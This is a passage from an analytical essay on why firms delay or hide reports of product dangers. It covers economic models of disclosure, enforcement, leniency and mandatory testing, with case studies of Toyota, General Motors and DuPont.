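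The two models also differ on what a court can learn. In Dye's, the court eventually learns what the seller knew. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski find that unrealistic and base damages on the gap between the value the market inferred from the firm's silence and the value in the next compulsory report. A firm that never received a signal can then owe damages, because it can't prove its ignorance. They also note an important limit on companies' liability for silence under US law. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission can't support a claim under one of the main rules against securities fraud unless it makes something the company did say misleading. Without a specific duty to report, a company may therefore be safer saying nothing than disclosing only part of what it knows.

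### Why bad news comes late

Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, ask when a manager will release bad news if hiding it may lead to a lawsuit. In their model, a firm starts with a sound asset that may go bad at any time. Only the manager sees this happen, but public news may expose it later, and he then pays a penalty for having said nothing.

Even a high risk of exposure won't make the manager report bad news at once every time. If the market expected him to, it would take silence as proof that all was well, the firm's price would jump, and hiding the bad news would become very profitable. Each side's expectations about the other can be correct only if the manager reports bad news some of the time, after a delay that the market can't predict.

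In a hypothetical example, a product becomes dangerous at a rate of 15% a year, and the truth about a dangerous product comes out at a rate of 20% a year. The firm earns $100 million a year multiplied by the probability the public assigns to its product being safe, and proving safety costs too much to be worthwhile. The firm pays a $300 million penalty if the truth about a hidden danger comes out, so hiding it costs $60 million a year on average.

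At first hiding earns more than $60 million a year, and the manager says nothing. Each year without a report makes people a little more suspicious, and after about five years the belief has fallen to 0.6, where hiding earns exactly that amount. From then on, a manager with bad news reports it at a rate of 17.5% a year. This is just enough to keep the belief at 0.6, because the absence of a report is now mildly good news.

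With a penalty of $400 million, the silent period shrinks to less than two years, and the rate of reporting afterwards rises to 55% a year. The manager reports immediately if the penalty is $500 million and never reports if it is $125 million or less. In this model, a larger penalty works partly by shortening the delay, so an agency that tracked only whether reports arrived would miss much of the penalty's effect.

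If the asset can recover, the manager waits longer, hoping the problem will go away before he has to mention it. A carmaker working on a repair, or a drug company waiting for a more favourable study, has the same reason to delay. Marinovic and Varas also consider a product with a fixed commercial life, such as a drug under patent. They predict that firms will hold back adverse news and release it in a cluster shortly before the patent expires, and that a longer patent will slow disclosure. They knew of no test of this prediction.

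The threat of a lawsuit also reduces how much good news firms publish. Silence has become a fairly good sign, so a firm with good news can save the cost of proving it. Franke and Simons (2023), in *Enforcement and disclosure*, likewise warn that enforcement can have unintended effects on voluntary disclosure. This loss is tolerable for a regulator of dangerous products, but it means that a fall in the total number of disclosures isn't evidence that enforcement has failed.

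These models have so far assumed that detection comes from outside at a fixed rate. Marinovic and Varas then let a whistle-blower choose how hard to look, with a reward if he proves concealment. Some concealment must now remain whatever the penalty, because if firms never hid anything, nobody would spend money on looking, and firms could then hide findings safely.

The chance that a silent firm is hiding something depends on the whistle-blower's reward rather than the fine. If the reward is ten times the average cost of exposing a guilty firm, that chance settles at one in ten. Doubling the fine alone does not change this, because the whistle-blower looks half as hard. A reward that grows with the fine avoids the problem. The US False Claims Act, for example, pays a whistle-blower 15% to 25% of what the government recovers if the Justice Department joins the case.

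Some evidence suggests that the risk of lawsuits increases disclosure overall. The American Accounting Association summarises research on companies in the western states of the Ninth Circuit, where a 1999 appeals court ruling made shareholder suits harder to bring. Companies there had issued about as many earnings forecasts as others, but after the ruling they issued fewer. When a 2007 Supreme Court decision largely reversed the change, they became more likely to issue forecasts again. Coincidence is unlikely to explain both shifts. As before, though, earnings forecasts are only an indirect guide to reports of product dangers.

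### What regulators have caught

Honda's $70 million penalty of January 2015 combined two penalties of $35 million, each the legal maximum at the time. One was for failing to report 1,729 claims of death or injury to NHTSA between 2003 and 2014, and the other was for failing to report warranty claims. The first works out at about $20,000 per unreported claim. Such a cap matters in the model because an agency that can't raise the fine has to rely on detection.

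Criminal cases have produced much larger sums. Marinovic and Varas cite the $1.2 billion that Toyota paid to settle a criminal investigation into its handling of unintended acceleration, a problem that led to the recall of 8.1 million vehicles. They also cite GlaxoSmithKline, which agreed in 2012 to plead guilty and pay $3 billion after withholding information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia. That settlement also covered the marketing of other drugs, and the criminal fine for withholding the Avandia data was about $243 million.

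If the chance of detection is one in ten, even a $1.2 billion penalty outweighs at most $133 million in profit protected by concealment. In the Avandia case, the government learned of two internal studies from four of the company's employees, which suggests that the chance of detection might have been low if they had not come forward.

Late reporting is easier to measure than concealment. In *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events to the US Food and Drug Administration* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2015), Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic examined about 1.6 million reports that companies had to file within 15 days. About 10% arrived late, and reports of patient deaths were more likely to be late than the rest. This could be because firms are reluctant to pass on their worst news or because deaths take longer to investigate.

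Device makers, who have 30 days to report an adverse event, did worse. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., *BMJ*, 2025) covers more than 4.4 million reports from late 2019 to the end of 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% on time, 4.5% late but within six months of learning of the event, and 9% later than that. The remaining 15% or so had missing or unusable dates, so it is unknown whether they were late. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. This suggests that lateness has more to do with the habits of particular companies than with a general difficulty in meeting the deadline, although large manufacturers file more reports of every kind.

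None of these figures measures how much firms hide. A report can be counted as late only because it was dated and eventually arrived. A finding that a company never reported and nobody else discovered appears in no database. A manufacturer could therefore report a thousand routine malfunctions on time, withhold one damning study, and still have a perfect record.

The record of fines is just as hard to interpret. In the model of Dahm and colleagues, an agency whose fines are large enough never collects one, because every firm reports. An agency that never detects a hidden finding also collects none. Telling the two apart requires a source of hidden findings that doesn't depend on the firm or the regulator, such as internal documents released in lawsuits, which cover only the companies that somebody had a reason to sue.

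## What follows a report: investigation, publicity and leniency

A firm deciding whether to hide a defect also has to predict how the regulator will respond to a report. The regulator may investigate at once or put the report aside, and in some countries it announces the investigation to every potential buyer. Cho and colleagues built their vehicle model to study this choice.

### A carmaker with a warning sign

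In the model, the law requires the carmaker to report any warning of a defect, even one that may be false. If the carmaker reports, the regulator investigates immediately only when the benefit to society outweighs the costs, including those of a recall and any lost sales. If the carmaker says nothing, the regulator may still investigate later, and is more likely to do so when the defect is more harmful.

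If an investigation confirms the defect, the carmaker must recall every car sold so far and compensate the owners. If the carmaker hid the warning, the regulator may also find out and fine it.

The US regulator, NHTSA, announces its investigations. Its British counterpart, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, told Cho and colleagues that it informs the public only if it confirms a defect. In the model, this is the only difference between the two countries.

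They set the model's values to resemble Toyota's unintended acceleration recalls of 2009 and 2010. They estimate an expected harm of about $125 per car, using rough legal settlements of $10 million for each of 89 deaths and $1 million for each of 57 injuries, spread over 8 million cars. The recall cost $250 per car. A car model stays on sale for five years, an investigation takes one year, and each car earns $2,000 before any of these costs.

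Their formulas give these average costs per car sold over the five years for a carmaker that is certain of a defect with an expected harm of $125.

| | Confidential investigation | Announced investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Carmaker reports | $75 | $95 |
| Carmaker hides the defect | $83 | $88 |

When investigations are confidential, reporting a defect costs a carmaker slightly less than hiding it. If it reports the defect, it recalls only the first year's cars. If it hides the defect, it has a 25% chance of being investigated later. That investigation ends on average three years into the model's life, when there are three times as many cars to recall.

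An announcement drives away about 6% of buyers for the year of the investigation. Because a carmaker that hides the defect may never face an investigation, this loss adds only $5 to the cost of hiding but $20 to the cost of reporting, so hiding is now cheaper.

Toyota's $1.2 billion penalty hardly affects these calculations because the carmaker has only a 5% chance of paying it. The regulator has a 25% chance of investigating later and, if it does, a 20% chance of discovering the cover-up. Cho and colleagues assumed the 20% because nobody knows the true figure.

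### Which defects stay hidden

The next table applies the same formulas to other defects. It gives the range of expected harm per car that the carmaker would hide.

| Chance that the defect exists | Hidden if investigations are announced | Hidden if investigations are confidential |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $69 to $139 | $47 to $112 |
| About 80% | $79 to $152 | $47 to $112 |
| About 50% | $144 to $200 | $47 to $112 |
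| About 20% | nothing | $48 to $112 |

The carmaker reports defects below each range because the regulator won't act on them at once, and reporting them protects the carmaker from a fine later. It reports defects above the range because a later investigation is too likely.

Uncertainty about whether a defect exists affects what a carmaker reports only when investigations are public. An announced investigation reduces sales even if the defect turns out not to exist, while a confidential one then costs the carmaker nothing. A carmaker that is unsure whether a defect is real will therefore hide a more serious defect under the US policy, with an expected harm of up to $227 per car when the chance of a defect is about 43%. Under the British policy, it never hides a defect with an expected harm above $112 per car.

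In the bottom row, the carmaker reports everything under the US policy, but only because the regulator never investigates such doubtful warnings immediately. The regulator considers the lost sales too large to justify doing so. A regulator can therefore receive every report and still leave dangerous cars on the road.

Using Toyota's values, Cho and colleagues find that confidential investigations produce higher social welfare than announced ones. Announcements would do better only if both the harm and the recall cost were far larger. In one example, where the recall costs $1,900 per car and the defect is about 80% likely to exist, the expected harm has to reach $1,902.

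This result arises partly because buyers in the model treat an announced suspicion as a proven defect, so announcements prevent many sales of sound cars. Welfare also counts injuries at their dollar value, alongside profits and the benefits of driving. If a regulator looks only at injuries, the comparison is closer, and confidentiality usually leads to somewhat more harm. The exceptions are cases where a confidential system would have investigated a defect, but announcements lead the carmaker to hide it or the regulator to leave it alone.

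The paper makes four recommendations:

- The regulator could spend more on investigating serious defects, so that announced investigations end sooner. In the $125 example, cutting the time from a year to six months makes reporting cost $48 per car and hiding $80, so the carmaker reports.
- It could tell buyers how likely the defect is, perhaps with a colour code. If buyers judged the probability correctly, the most serious defect that the carmaker hides would fall from $227 to $165.
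- It could keep investigations confidential only when the possible harm is large, which for Toyota's values means above $112 per car.
- It could announce only the second of NHTSA's two phases. The first usually takes up to four months and decides whether a fuller analysis is worthwhile.

Under the third proposal, drivers would hear nothing about the most dangerous suspected defects while the regulator investigates them. The fourth proposal would limit their wait to a few months.

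### Toyota

Toyota's unintended acceleration involved two defects, which the calibration treats as one. A loose or badly fitting floor mat could trap the accelerator at full throttle, and a plastic part inside some pedals could make them stick partway down. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, Toyota admitted what it had known about both.

In 2007 NHTSA opened an investigation into Toyota's Lexus ES350 and named other models that might have the same floor mat problem. Toyota's own investigation found that most of these models had features that made a trapped pedal more likely, such as too little space between the pressed pedal and the floor. Toyota didn't share these results with NHTSA, which accepted a recall of 55,000 mats and no cars. In an internal email, Toyota staff celebrated avoiding more than $100 million in costs. Toyota's engineers then set a minimum gap of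 10 millimetres, but only for models due for a full redesign, which happened every three to five years.

On 28 August 2009 a floor mat trapped the accelerator of an ES350 in San Diego, and the crash killed four people. At about the same time, Toyota's staff in California told headquarters in a memo that a sticking pedal in another car was "critical". The company already knew about the fault from customers in Europe, who had complained since 2008, and had begun changing the pedals in new European cars that spring.

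Toyota reproduced the fault in an American pedal by 17 September. On 5 October its engineers ordered new pedals for US production. On 21 October they and their managers cancelled the order orally and told staff to write nothing down, so that NHTSA wouldn't learn of the problem.

In November Toyota reported selectively to NHTSA. It disclosed three Corollas with sticking pedals and several similar cases, but left out the European complaints, the redesigned pedals, the cancelled order and the earlier American cases. Meanwhile, it assured the public that it had dealt with the root cause of unintended acceleration.

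Toyota disclosed the pedal redesign on 16 January 2010, after more complaints had arrived and while a news outlet was preparing a story about one of them. It issued a recall five days later. It continued to tell the public and Congress that it had discovered the problem in October, and did not give NHTSA a timeline that included the August cases until late March.

NHTSA's fines were small by comparison. Cho and colleagues list two in 2010, of $16.4 million and $32.4 million, which together come to less than half of what Toyota thought it had saved in 2007. The $1.2 billion penalty came four years later, under an agreement with federal prosecutors, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Toyota Motor Corporation* (2014). Toyota accepted a wire fraud charge and an independent monitor, and the prosecutors deferred the case for three years. The charge was about misleading customers, so Toyota's public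 reassurances cost it far more than its silence towards NHTSA.

### General Motors

General Motors (GM) sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. When it did, the engine stopped and the front airbags could fail to deploy. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (2015), GM's engineers knew before production began in 2002 that the switch moved too easily. A prototype had failed GM's specification, but the engineer in charge approved it.

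Drivers began to report stalled engines in 2004 and 2005. The engineers decided this was not a safety problem and sent dealers some advice. They also rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar per car. In June 2005 GM told the public the switch was no danger.

By the spring of 2012, GM staff investigating airbag failures had traced some of them to the ignition switch and knew of deaths it might have caused. Supervisors and company lawyers knew too. GM did not tell NHTSA until February 2014, about 20 months later, although the rules allow five working days. In the meantime, its dealers sold used cars with the switch and certified them as safe.

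The criminal charges cover GM's conduct from 2012, when it knew it had a safety defect. For years before that, its engineers had classified the stalling as an inconvenience, which probably helped delay the reporting deadline.

NHTSA also had much of the evidence. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper sent the agency a report on a crash that killed two teenage girls. The report linked the airbags' failure to the ignition switch. PBS's *Safety agency mishandled GM recall, House panel says* reports that two outside investigations commissioned by NHTSA reached the same conclusion. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* concludes that the agency could have identified the defect in 2007.

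NHTSA's staff never connected these reports, partly because they had an outdated idea of how airbags worked. Bangkok Post's *US regulators twice failed to probe GM* reports that the staff compared complaint numbers, saw nothing unusual about the GM cars, and declined to open a formal investigation in 2007 and again in 2010. In the model, serious harm makes a later investigation more likely, but in this case the agency did not investigate even though people had died.

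By September 2015 GM had acknowledged 15 deaths. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts*, a 2015 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, linked the switches to more than 110 deaths. GM paid NHTSA $35 million, the legal maximum according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *General Motors agrees to pay maximum $35 million penalty*. It paid another $900 million to settle the criminal case, on terms much like Toyota's.

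### Why the known cases are American

Cho and colleagues note that most recent high-profile cover-ups came to light in the United States rather than Britain, and they take this as support for their model. The support is weak because the public only knows about cover-ups that failed. American prosecutors investigated Toyota for four years and published what they found in its internal documents. A country that investigates less, or does so in private, will have fewer known cover-ups even if its carmakers hide just as much.

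Much of what outsiders know about how Toyota handled European complaints of sticking pedals, for example, comes from the American investigation. The fault appeared in Europe first, and Toyota sent its European distributors repair instructions in early 2009 without holding a recall. NHTSA later said that Toyota had also issued repair procedures to 31 European countries that September. Toyota Canada denied only that it had received them.

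The American policy is also less public than the model assumes. The DOT Office of Inspector General testified that NHTSA does considerable investigative work before it opens a formal investigation. Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy critical of the agency, accuses NHTSA of running undisclosed, unofficial investigations.

Publicity can also help the regulator in a way that the model leaves out. On 25 September 2009 NHTSA asked Toyota to file a defect report on eight models and said it would open an investigation if Toyota refused. Toyota agreed within three days. In January 2010 it added three more models to the recall to avoid another investigation. A firm will sometimes pay for a recall to prevent the announcement of an investigation, but the threat works only if the regulator already suspects the defect.

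The effect that Cho and colleagues describe is still plausible, since a carmaker has less reason to make a report that it expects will reduce its sales. But we can infer very little about the size of the effect from the difference in known cover-ups between the two countries.

### A discount for owning up

A regulator can also reduce the fine for those who report. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the theory in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). An offender who reports himself pays slightly less than the fine he would face, on average, if he kept quiet.

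Suppose an agency oversees 1,000 firms and 100 of them have broken a rule. It investigates one firm in five, at a cost of $1 million each, and fines every offender it catches $300 million. An offender therefore expects to pay $60 million. The agency now offers to reduce the fine to $59 million for any firm that reports itself before an investigation starts.

All 100 offenders accept the discount. Breaking the rule still costs about $60 million, so firms are hardly more tempted to do it. The agency now investigates one in five of the remaining 900 firms, which means 180 investigations instead of 200 and saves $20 million. It must still carry out those 180, because firms accept the discount only while they have a reason to fear an investigation.

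For dangerous products, the larger benefit is probably speed. The agency used to find 20 of the 100 offenders and now hears from all of them, so it can have the danger removed. Robert Innes argued for this benefit in *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (1999).

The scheme works less well when the firm has more to lose than the fine. In the example, the offence is over and the offender risks only a fine. An adverse finding about a product that is still on sale also threatens future profit. Suppose this profit is $100 million and the firm loses all of it if the finding comes out. Reporting then costs $100 million even if the agency forgives the fine completely, while hiding costs an average of $80 million, one fifth of the lost profit and the fine together. The firm will therefore hide the finding unless the fine for hiding exceeds $400 million.

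Firms also differ in how likely they are to be caught, so those best at hiding offences will reject an offer made to all firms at a single price. A firm with a 10% chance of being caught expects to pay $30 million and will not accept an offer of $59 million. The agency could lower its price to $29 million, but that would also cut the cost of the offence from $59 million to $29 million for firms with a 20% chance.

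If a reduced penalty for reporting is always available, a firm can hide a finding while it feels safe and report it when a journalist starts asking questions. Agencies therefore usually refuse the reduction once an investigation has begun.

GM received a different kind of leniency. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, said the company's cooperation had made the settlement less severe (Michigan Public, 2015), and prosecutors praised its internal investigation, but this cooperation came after the recall. Such cooperation helps prosecutors establish the facts, but rewarding it lowers the expected penalty for the next firm that hides a problem. If a firm facing a $1.2 billion penalty can expect a 25% reduction for cooperating once caught, then at a one-in-ten chance of detection its expected penalty falls from $120 million to $90 million. A firm that reports unprompted should get a much bigger reduction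 than one that cooperates after it is caught.

No agency can waive the claims of injured customers, either. Cho and colleagues write that GM set aside $625 million for damages. When a report is likely to lead to lawsuits on that scale, a discount on the fine may make little difference.

### The chemical amnesty

In 1991 the EPA offered chemical companies a discount of this kind. The law had required them to report substantial risks since 1977, but many had unsubmitted studies in their files, sometimes because they were unsure what the law covered. The agency's Compliance Audit Program invited them to search their files and submit whatever they should have reported.

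The EPA set the penalties in advance. A company paid $15,000 for each overdue study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. The ordinary maximum was $25,000 per day for each violation, or about $9 million a year for a single study. At $6,000 each, a company reached the cap with its 167th study and could submit the rest without further penalty. The cap gave companies with a lot to report a good reason to submit everything at once.

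Companies submitted more than 10,000 studies. Ordinary enforcement had failed to obtain these studies for up to 14 years, so they are rare direct evidence of how much a regulator can miss. But with penalties this low, a cautious lawyer would have submitted every doubtful study, so the count doesn't show that companies had deliberately concealed 10,000 dangers.

The total also can't show what companies withheld. DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon. In 1981 it found PFOA in the blood of a baby born to one of its workers, which indicated that the chemical could pass from mother to fetus. By 1991 it also knew that PFOA had reached public drinking water near its plant in West Virginia. The EPA alleged that DuPont should have reported the first finding in 1981 and had not done so by 2001, a period that included the amnesty.

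The EPA got the evidence from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who was suing DuPont on behalf of a local farmer and had obtained its internal documents. DuPont argued that it had not been required to report the information. In December 2005 it settled without admitting liability, agreeing to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA described the penalty as the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained.

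Under the amnesty, the 1981 finding would have cost DuPont at most $15,000, so the fee can hardly have deterred it from reporting. Reporting would have invited regulation of a valuable chemical and lawsuits from people exposed to it, so even a free pardon would not have been enough. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, the company it had spun off, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,550 such suits.

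### Do firms that report themselves behave better?

In 1995 the EPA made leniency permanent with its Audit Policy, which covers violations of environmental law in general. A firm that finds a violation through its own audits, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid all of the punitive part of the fine. If it found the violation in another voluntary way, that part is reduced by 75%. The agency can still take back any money the firm saved by breaking the rules. Since 2000, firms have had 21 days to report.

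The firm must report before the government or an outsider would have found the violation anyway, and the policy doesn't apply to violations that caused serious actual harm. A company that discovers its product has already injured people therefore gets little from the policy.

Firms mostly use the EPA's self-audit policy for minor matters. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared self-reported violations with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported ones were typically less serious and more often concerned missing paperwork. The theory predicts this if reporting a serious violation costs a firm much more than the fine.

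Firms that come forward seem to improve. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that regulators shifted their attention away from facilities that had reported their own violations, and that these facilities went on to have better compliance and environmental performance. The policy may not have caused all of the change, because managers who chose to report may have already intended to improve.

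Inspections still matter. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that plants covered by the Clean Air Act were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them closely. Plants with a poor record were much less likely to keep those promises, so a regulator that inspects every firm that reports itself less often will relax its checks on some of the firms that most need them.

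## Why a duty to report can discourage testing

Fines and amnesties get firms to report findings they already have. But a firm that expects to suffer for a bad result can skip the test, and then it has nothing to report and breaks no law.

In Matthews and Postlewaite's model (*Quality Testing and Disclosure*, 1985), a seller that is free to withhold its test results tests its product and discloses what it finds, but it may choose not to test if the law makes disclosure mandatory.

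### A free test that the firm refuses

Suppose a test costs nothing and always shows whether the product is safe. The regulator initially believes there is a 0.8 probability that the product is safe. The firm earns $100 million if everyone knows the product is safe, nothing if everyone knows it is dangerous, and $90 million if the belief stays at 0.8.

Under voluntary disclosure, the regulator can't trust a firm that claims not to have tested. If it did, the firm could test in secret, show a good result and hide a bad one. That would earn it $98 million on average instead of $90 million. The regulator therefore takes silence as a sign of a hidden bad result, so the firm has to test and show whatever it finds, and it earns $80 million on average.

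If we add a duty to report that every firm obeys, silence means that the firm hasn't tested, so the belief stays at 0.8. An untested product earns $90 million and a tested one still averages $80 million, so the firm refuses the free test. The duty makes the firm $10 million better off, and the regulator learns nothing.

Matthews and Postlewaite allow that information can make buyers worse off. If the products already exist, learning their quality mainly changes their prices, so a buyer of a good product pays more and has less money left. If buyers also value money more when the product is good, both they and the seller can prefer not to know the quality. With dangerous products, buyers seem more likely to value money more when the product is bad, because an injured buyer needs it more.

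### What a test is worth to the firm

Most tests cost money. In the 100-product example, *q* is 0.8, a test gives a conclusive result half the time, and nobody detects a hidden danger. Let *V* again be $100 million times the square of the belief. If the regulator expects the firm to test, the model of Dahm and colleagues gives these profits before the cost of the test.

| | Firm may hide bad results | Firm must report everything |
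|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety (40% of tests) | $100 million | $100 million |
| Proof of danger (10%) | $44 million | nothing |
| No clear result (50%) | $44 million | $64 million |
| Average with a test | $67 million | $72 million |
| Without a test | $44 million | $64 million |
| Most the firm would pay for the test | $22 million | $8 million |

Dahm and colleagues give the price per unit of precision, which is the chance of a conclusive result. Dividing the last row by one half gives about $44 million per unit if the firm may hide bad results and $16 million if it must report them.

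A firm facing a test that costs $12 million would run it under voluntary disclosure but skip it under a duty to report. The freedom to hide a bad result accounts for only about $4 million of the $14 million difference in the last row. The other $10 million comes from suspicion of untested products, and the duty removes that suspicion.

If the regulator doesn't expect the firm to run a test, it is less suspicious when the firm reports nothing. Under voluntary disclosure, the firm would then pay at most $14 million for a test.

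Under a duty to report, whether the firm tests at all depends on the shape of *V*. If profit rose in proportion to the regulator's belief, good and bad news would cancel out on average and the firm would pay nothing for a test. But the firm can have a reason to avoid testing if the regulator lets a product stay on sale whenever its belief is at least 0.6. When the belief is 0.8, the firm already earns the full $100 million, and a test has a one-in-ten chance of losing it that profit. The firm would pay up to $10 million to avoid the test.

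### When the extra testing is worth having

More testing is not always better, because tests use up money that society could spend on something else. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to acquire information, and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. (Buyers are different in this model. They may need the freedom to keep quiet, or they won't look for useful information.)

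Polinsky and Shavell trace their result for sellers to the assumption that a seller collects the whole gain from a sale. Such a seller already weighs the value of a test correctly when it must disclose the result, so any testing beyond that is wasteful. A monopolist that charges everyone the same price can't collect the whole gain, because some of the benefit of better information goes to its buyers, so it will usually test too little when it must disclose the results.

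Suppose a product is equally likely to be harmless or to do $8 of damage per unit. The most eager buyer would pay $10 more than the production cost for a harmless unit, and each $1 increase in price drives away a million buyers. Under a duty to report, a firm that tests earns $25 million if the product is harmless and $1 million if it isn't, or $13 million on average. Without a test it earns $9 million, so it will pay up to $4 million for one. Buyers gain another $2 million on average from knowing the result, so the test is worth $6 million to society.

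If the test costs $5 million, the firm skips it under the duty, and society loses a test worth having. Under voluntary disclosure, the firm runs the test because it would be willing to pay at least $8 million for it. Every firm in this position does the same, so a firm that stays silent reveals that its product is dangerous. But the firm would also run a $7 million test, which costs more than the information is worth to society, so the duty gives the better result in that case.

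Polinsky and Shavell let the cost of testing differ from firm to firm, so some firms never test, and firms with bad results can pretend to be among them. Buyers then buy too much from firms that are hiding a danger and too little from firms that haven't tested. Whether the additional testing makes up for these mistakes depends on the model's parameter values, and the paper proves only that either rule can be better. It also leaves out harm to people who never bought the product. Including that harm would make testing more valuable to society and hiding a result more harmful.

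Firms usually know something before they test, which is another complication. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that if owners start out better informed than buyers, a duty to disclose no longer gives the ideal outcome, and voluntary disclosure can be the better rule.

The figures in the table suggest why. Suppose the regulator's prior is still 0.8, but the firm's engineers privately put the chance that the product is safe at 0.5. Under the duty, the firm would earn $57 million on average if it tested and $64 million if it didn't, so it would refuse even a free test. Any firm that privately puts the chance below 0.64 would do the same. Under voluntary disclosure, the firm with the 0.5 estimate would still pay up to $14 million for a test, because it could hide a bad result. The duty therefore discourages testing most among the firms that most strongly suspect their products are unsafe.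 In time, a regulator should come to distrust untested products for this reason, which would restore some of the pressure to test.

### If the firm pays for the harm

Polinsky and Shavell find that the choice of rule doesn't matter under *strict liability*, where a firm must compensate everyone its product injures, however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation don't care how dangerous the product is, so bad news doesn't reduce their demand and the firm loses nothing by disclosing it.

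The firm still has some reason to test, because it can use the result to estimate how much compensation it will pay and set its price accordingly. In the last example, it would pay up to $4 million for the test, the same as under the duty to report. Strict liability therefore removes the motive to hide a danger but doesn't solve the problem of too little testing.

Under a *negligence* rule, a firm pays for harm only if it took too little care in making the product. Firms in the model take enough care to avoid paying, so buyers bear the harm and the earlier results hold again.

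Buyers may also be able to protect themselves, for instance by taking a drug with meals. A firm under strict liability then gains by telling them about a danger, as long as careless buyers lose their right to compensation. Disclosure lets buyers take the right precautions, which reduces what the firm has to pay.

All this assumes that victims are fully compensated. But a patient may never learn which drug caused a heart attack, and a company may not have enough money to pay for a disaster. To the extent that victims go uncompensated, bad news about a product still reduces demand. If a regulator can ban the product, the firm also has a reason to hide bad news even when victims are fully compensated.

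### Why a weaker fine can produce more reports

In Dahm and colleagues' model, enforcement reduces the value of a test even when the fine is too small to stop firms from hiding what they find. Suppose the agency catches one in five of the dangerous products among the 100, as in the earlier discussion of the three reporting regimes.

| Fine for hiding a bad finding | Bad findings reported, if the firm tests | Most the firm would pay for the test |
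|---|---|---|
| $100 million | none | $18 million |
| $204 million | none | $16 million |
| $240 million | about 55% | $11 million |
| $278 million or more | all | $7 million |

Suppose the test costs $10 million. With a fine of $240 million, the firm can be willing to test, and it then reports about half of its bad findings. With a fine of $278 million, it would report all of them, but it no longer tests, so the agency learns of fewer bad findings than it does with the lower fine.

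Once the fine is high enough for full reporting, raising it further doesn't discourage testing any more, since no firm ever pays it. Inspecting products more does discourage testing further. If the agency catches two in five dangerous products, the firm will pay only up to about $5 million for the test, because of the confidence effect described earlier. It would still pay up to $8 million if the agency audited its files instead.

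Dahm and colleagues also construct an example in which one policy has to cover two markets. Testing is free in both. The first market has two buyers, one more cautious than the other, and the second has one. Each buyer purchases only if sufficiently confident of the product's safety. Welfare is profit plus the benefit to buyers, minus side effects and the cost of inspection.

| Detection rate | Fine | Total welfare |
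|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | none | 1,202 |
| 9% | high enough to end all hiding | 1,161 |
| 34% | 990 | 1,227 |
| 36% | 1,000 | 933 |
| 63% | 300 | 1,208 |

Under the best of these policies, the 34% one, the first firm reports everything and the second still hides its bad results. A slightly stricter policy makes the second firm report them too, so its customer becomes willing to buy without proof of safety. The second firm then has no reason to test, and people suffer side effects that a test would have prevented.

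The best policy beats no enforcement by only 2%, while the slightly stricter one loses 22%. This sharp drop depends on a customer who switches suddenly from distrust to trust, and a market with many different buyers would respond more gradually. Dahm and colleagues say that enforcement improved welfare in most of the examples they explored.

### Requiring the test

An obvious response is to require firms to test as well as report. Matthews and Postlewaite discuss such laws at the end of their paper, and drug regulators have long required trials before approval.

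But the regulator has to know which danger to test for and how much testing is worthwhile. Polinsky and Shavell point out that it can't properly regulate the decision to test if it can't see what the test costs. In the example where the information was worth $6 million, requiring the test helps if it costs $5 million and does harm if it costs $7 million. The firm has a strong incentive to say it costs $7 million.

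*Test Design* studies sellers who choose what to measure and what to disclose, and finds that simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate the market. According to the paper, a planner could get better information and reduce wasteful testing by raising the standard for a pass.

Each rule needs somebody to observe something different.

| Rule | What the regulator or a court must be able to observe |
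|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | The evidence that the firm chooses to show |
| Duty to report | Whether the firm has a finding, at least some of the time |
| Strict liability | The harm, and that the product caused it |
| Required testing | Whether the firm ran the test properly, and what the test costs |

The second row depends on strong assumptions. Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor can certify that a firm knows nothing, but that the state can sometimes discover what the firm knows. They admit that these assumptions are in some tension but defend them by citing the state's power to compel testimony and demand documents.

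Observing a firm's testing can leave a regulator worse off if it can't require the testing. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022), a sender chooses what evidence to gather and then whether to pay for a certificate that proves it. If the audience can see the gathering, the sender chooses to learn nothing useful, and nobody suspects it of hiding anything. If the gathering is secret and cheap enough, the sender gathers evidence. The audience is never worse off when it can't watch, and is often better off. A visible decision not to test has much the same effect as the duty in the first example, because both make the firm's ignorance believable.

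One US reporting rule treats a device maker as knowing whatever it could learn by testing its device, so the company gains little by leaving a suspect device untested. The Consumer Product Safety Commission similarly presumes that a firm knows what a diligent inquiry would have found. Both rules help most once the firm has received a complaint and can investigate a specific problem. They do much less about a slow-acting hazard that nobody yet suspects.

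### Testing that competes with the product

A firm's best engineers can't look for dangers in a product and make it work at the same time. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus build their model in *Regulation and responsible innovation* (2026) on this conflict. The more resources a firm devotes to looking for harm, which they call responsible innovation, the lower its chance of having a product to sell. The regulator can act only after the launch. It may investigate, ban the product, or allow it and impose a fine, but it can't fine the firm without proof of harm.

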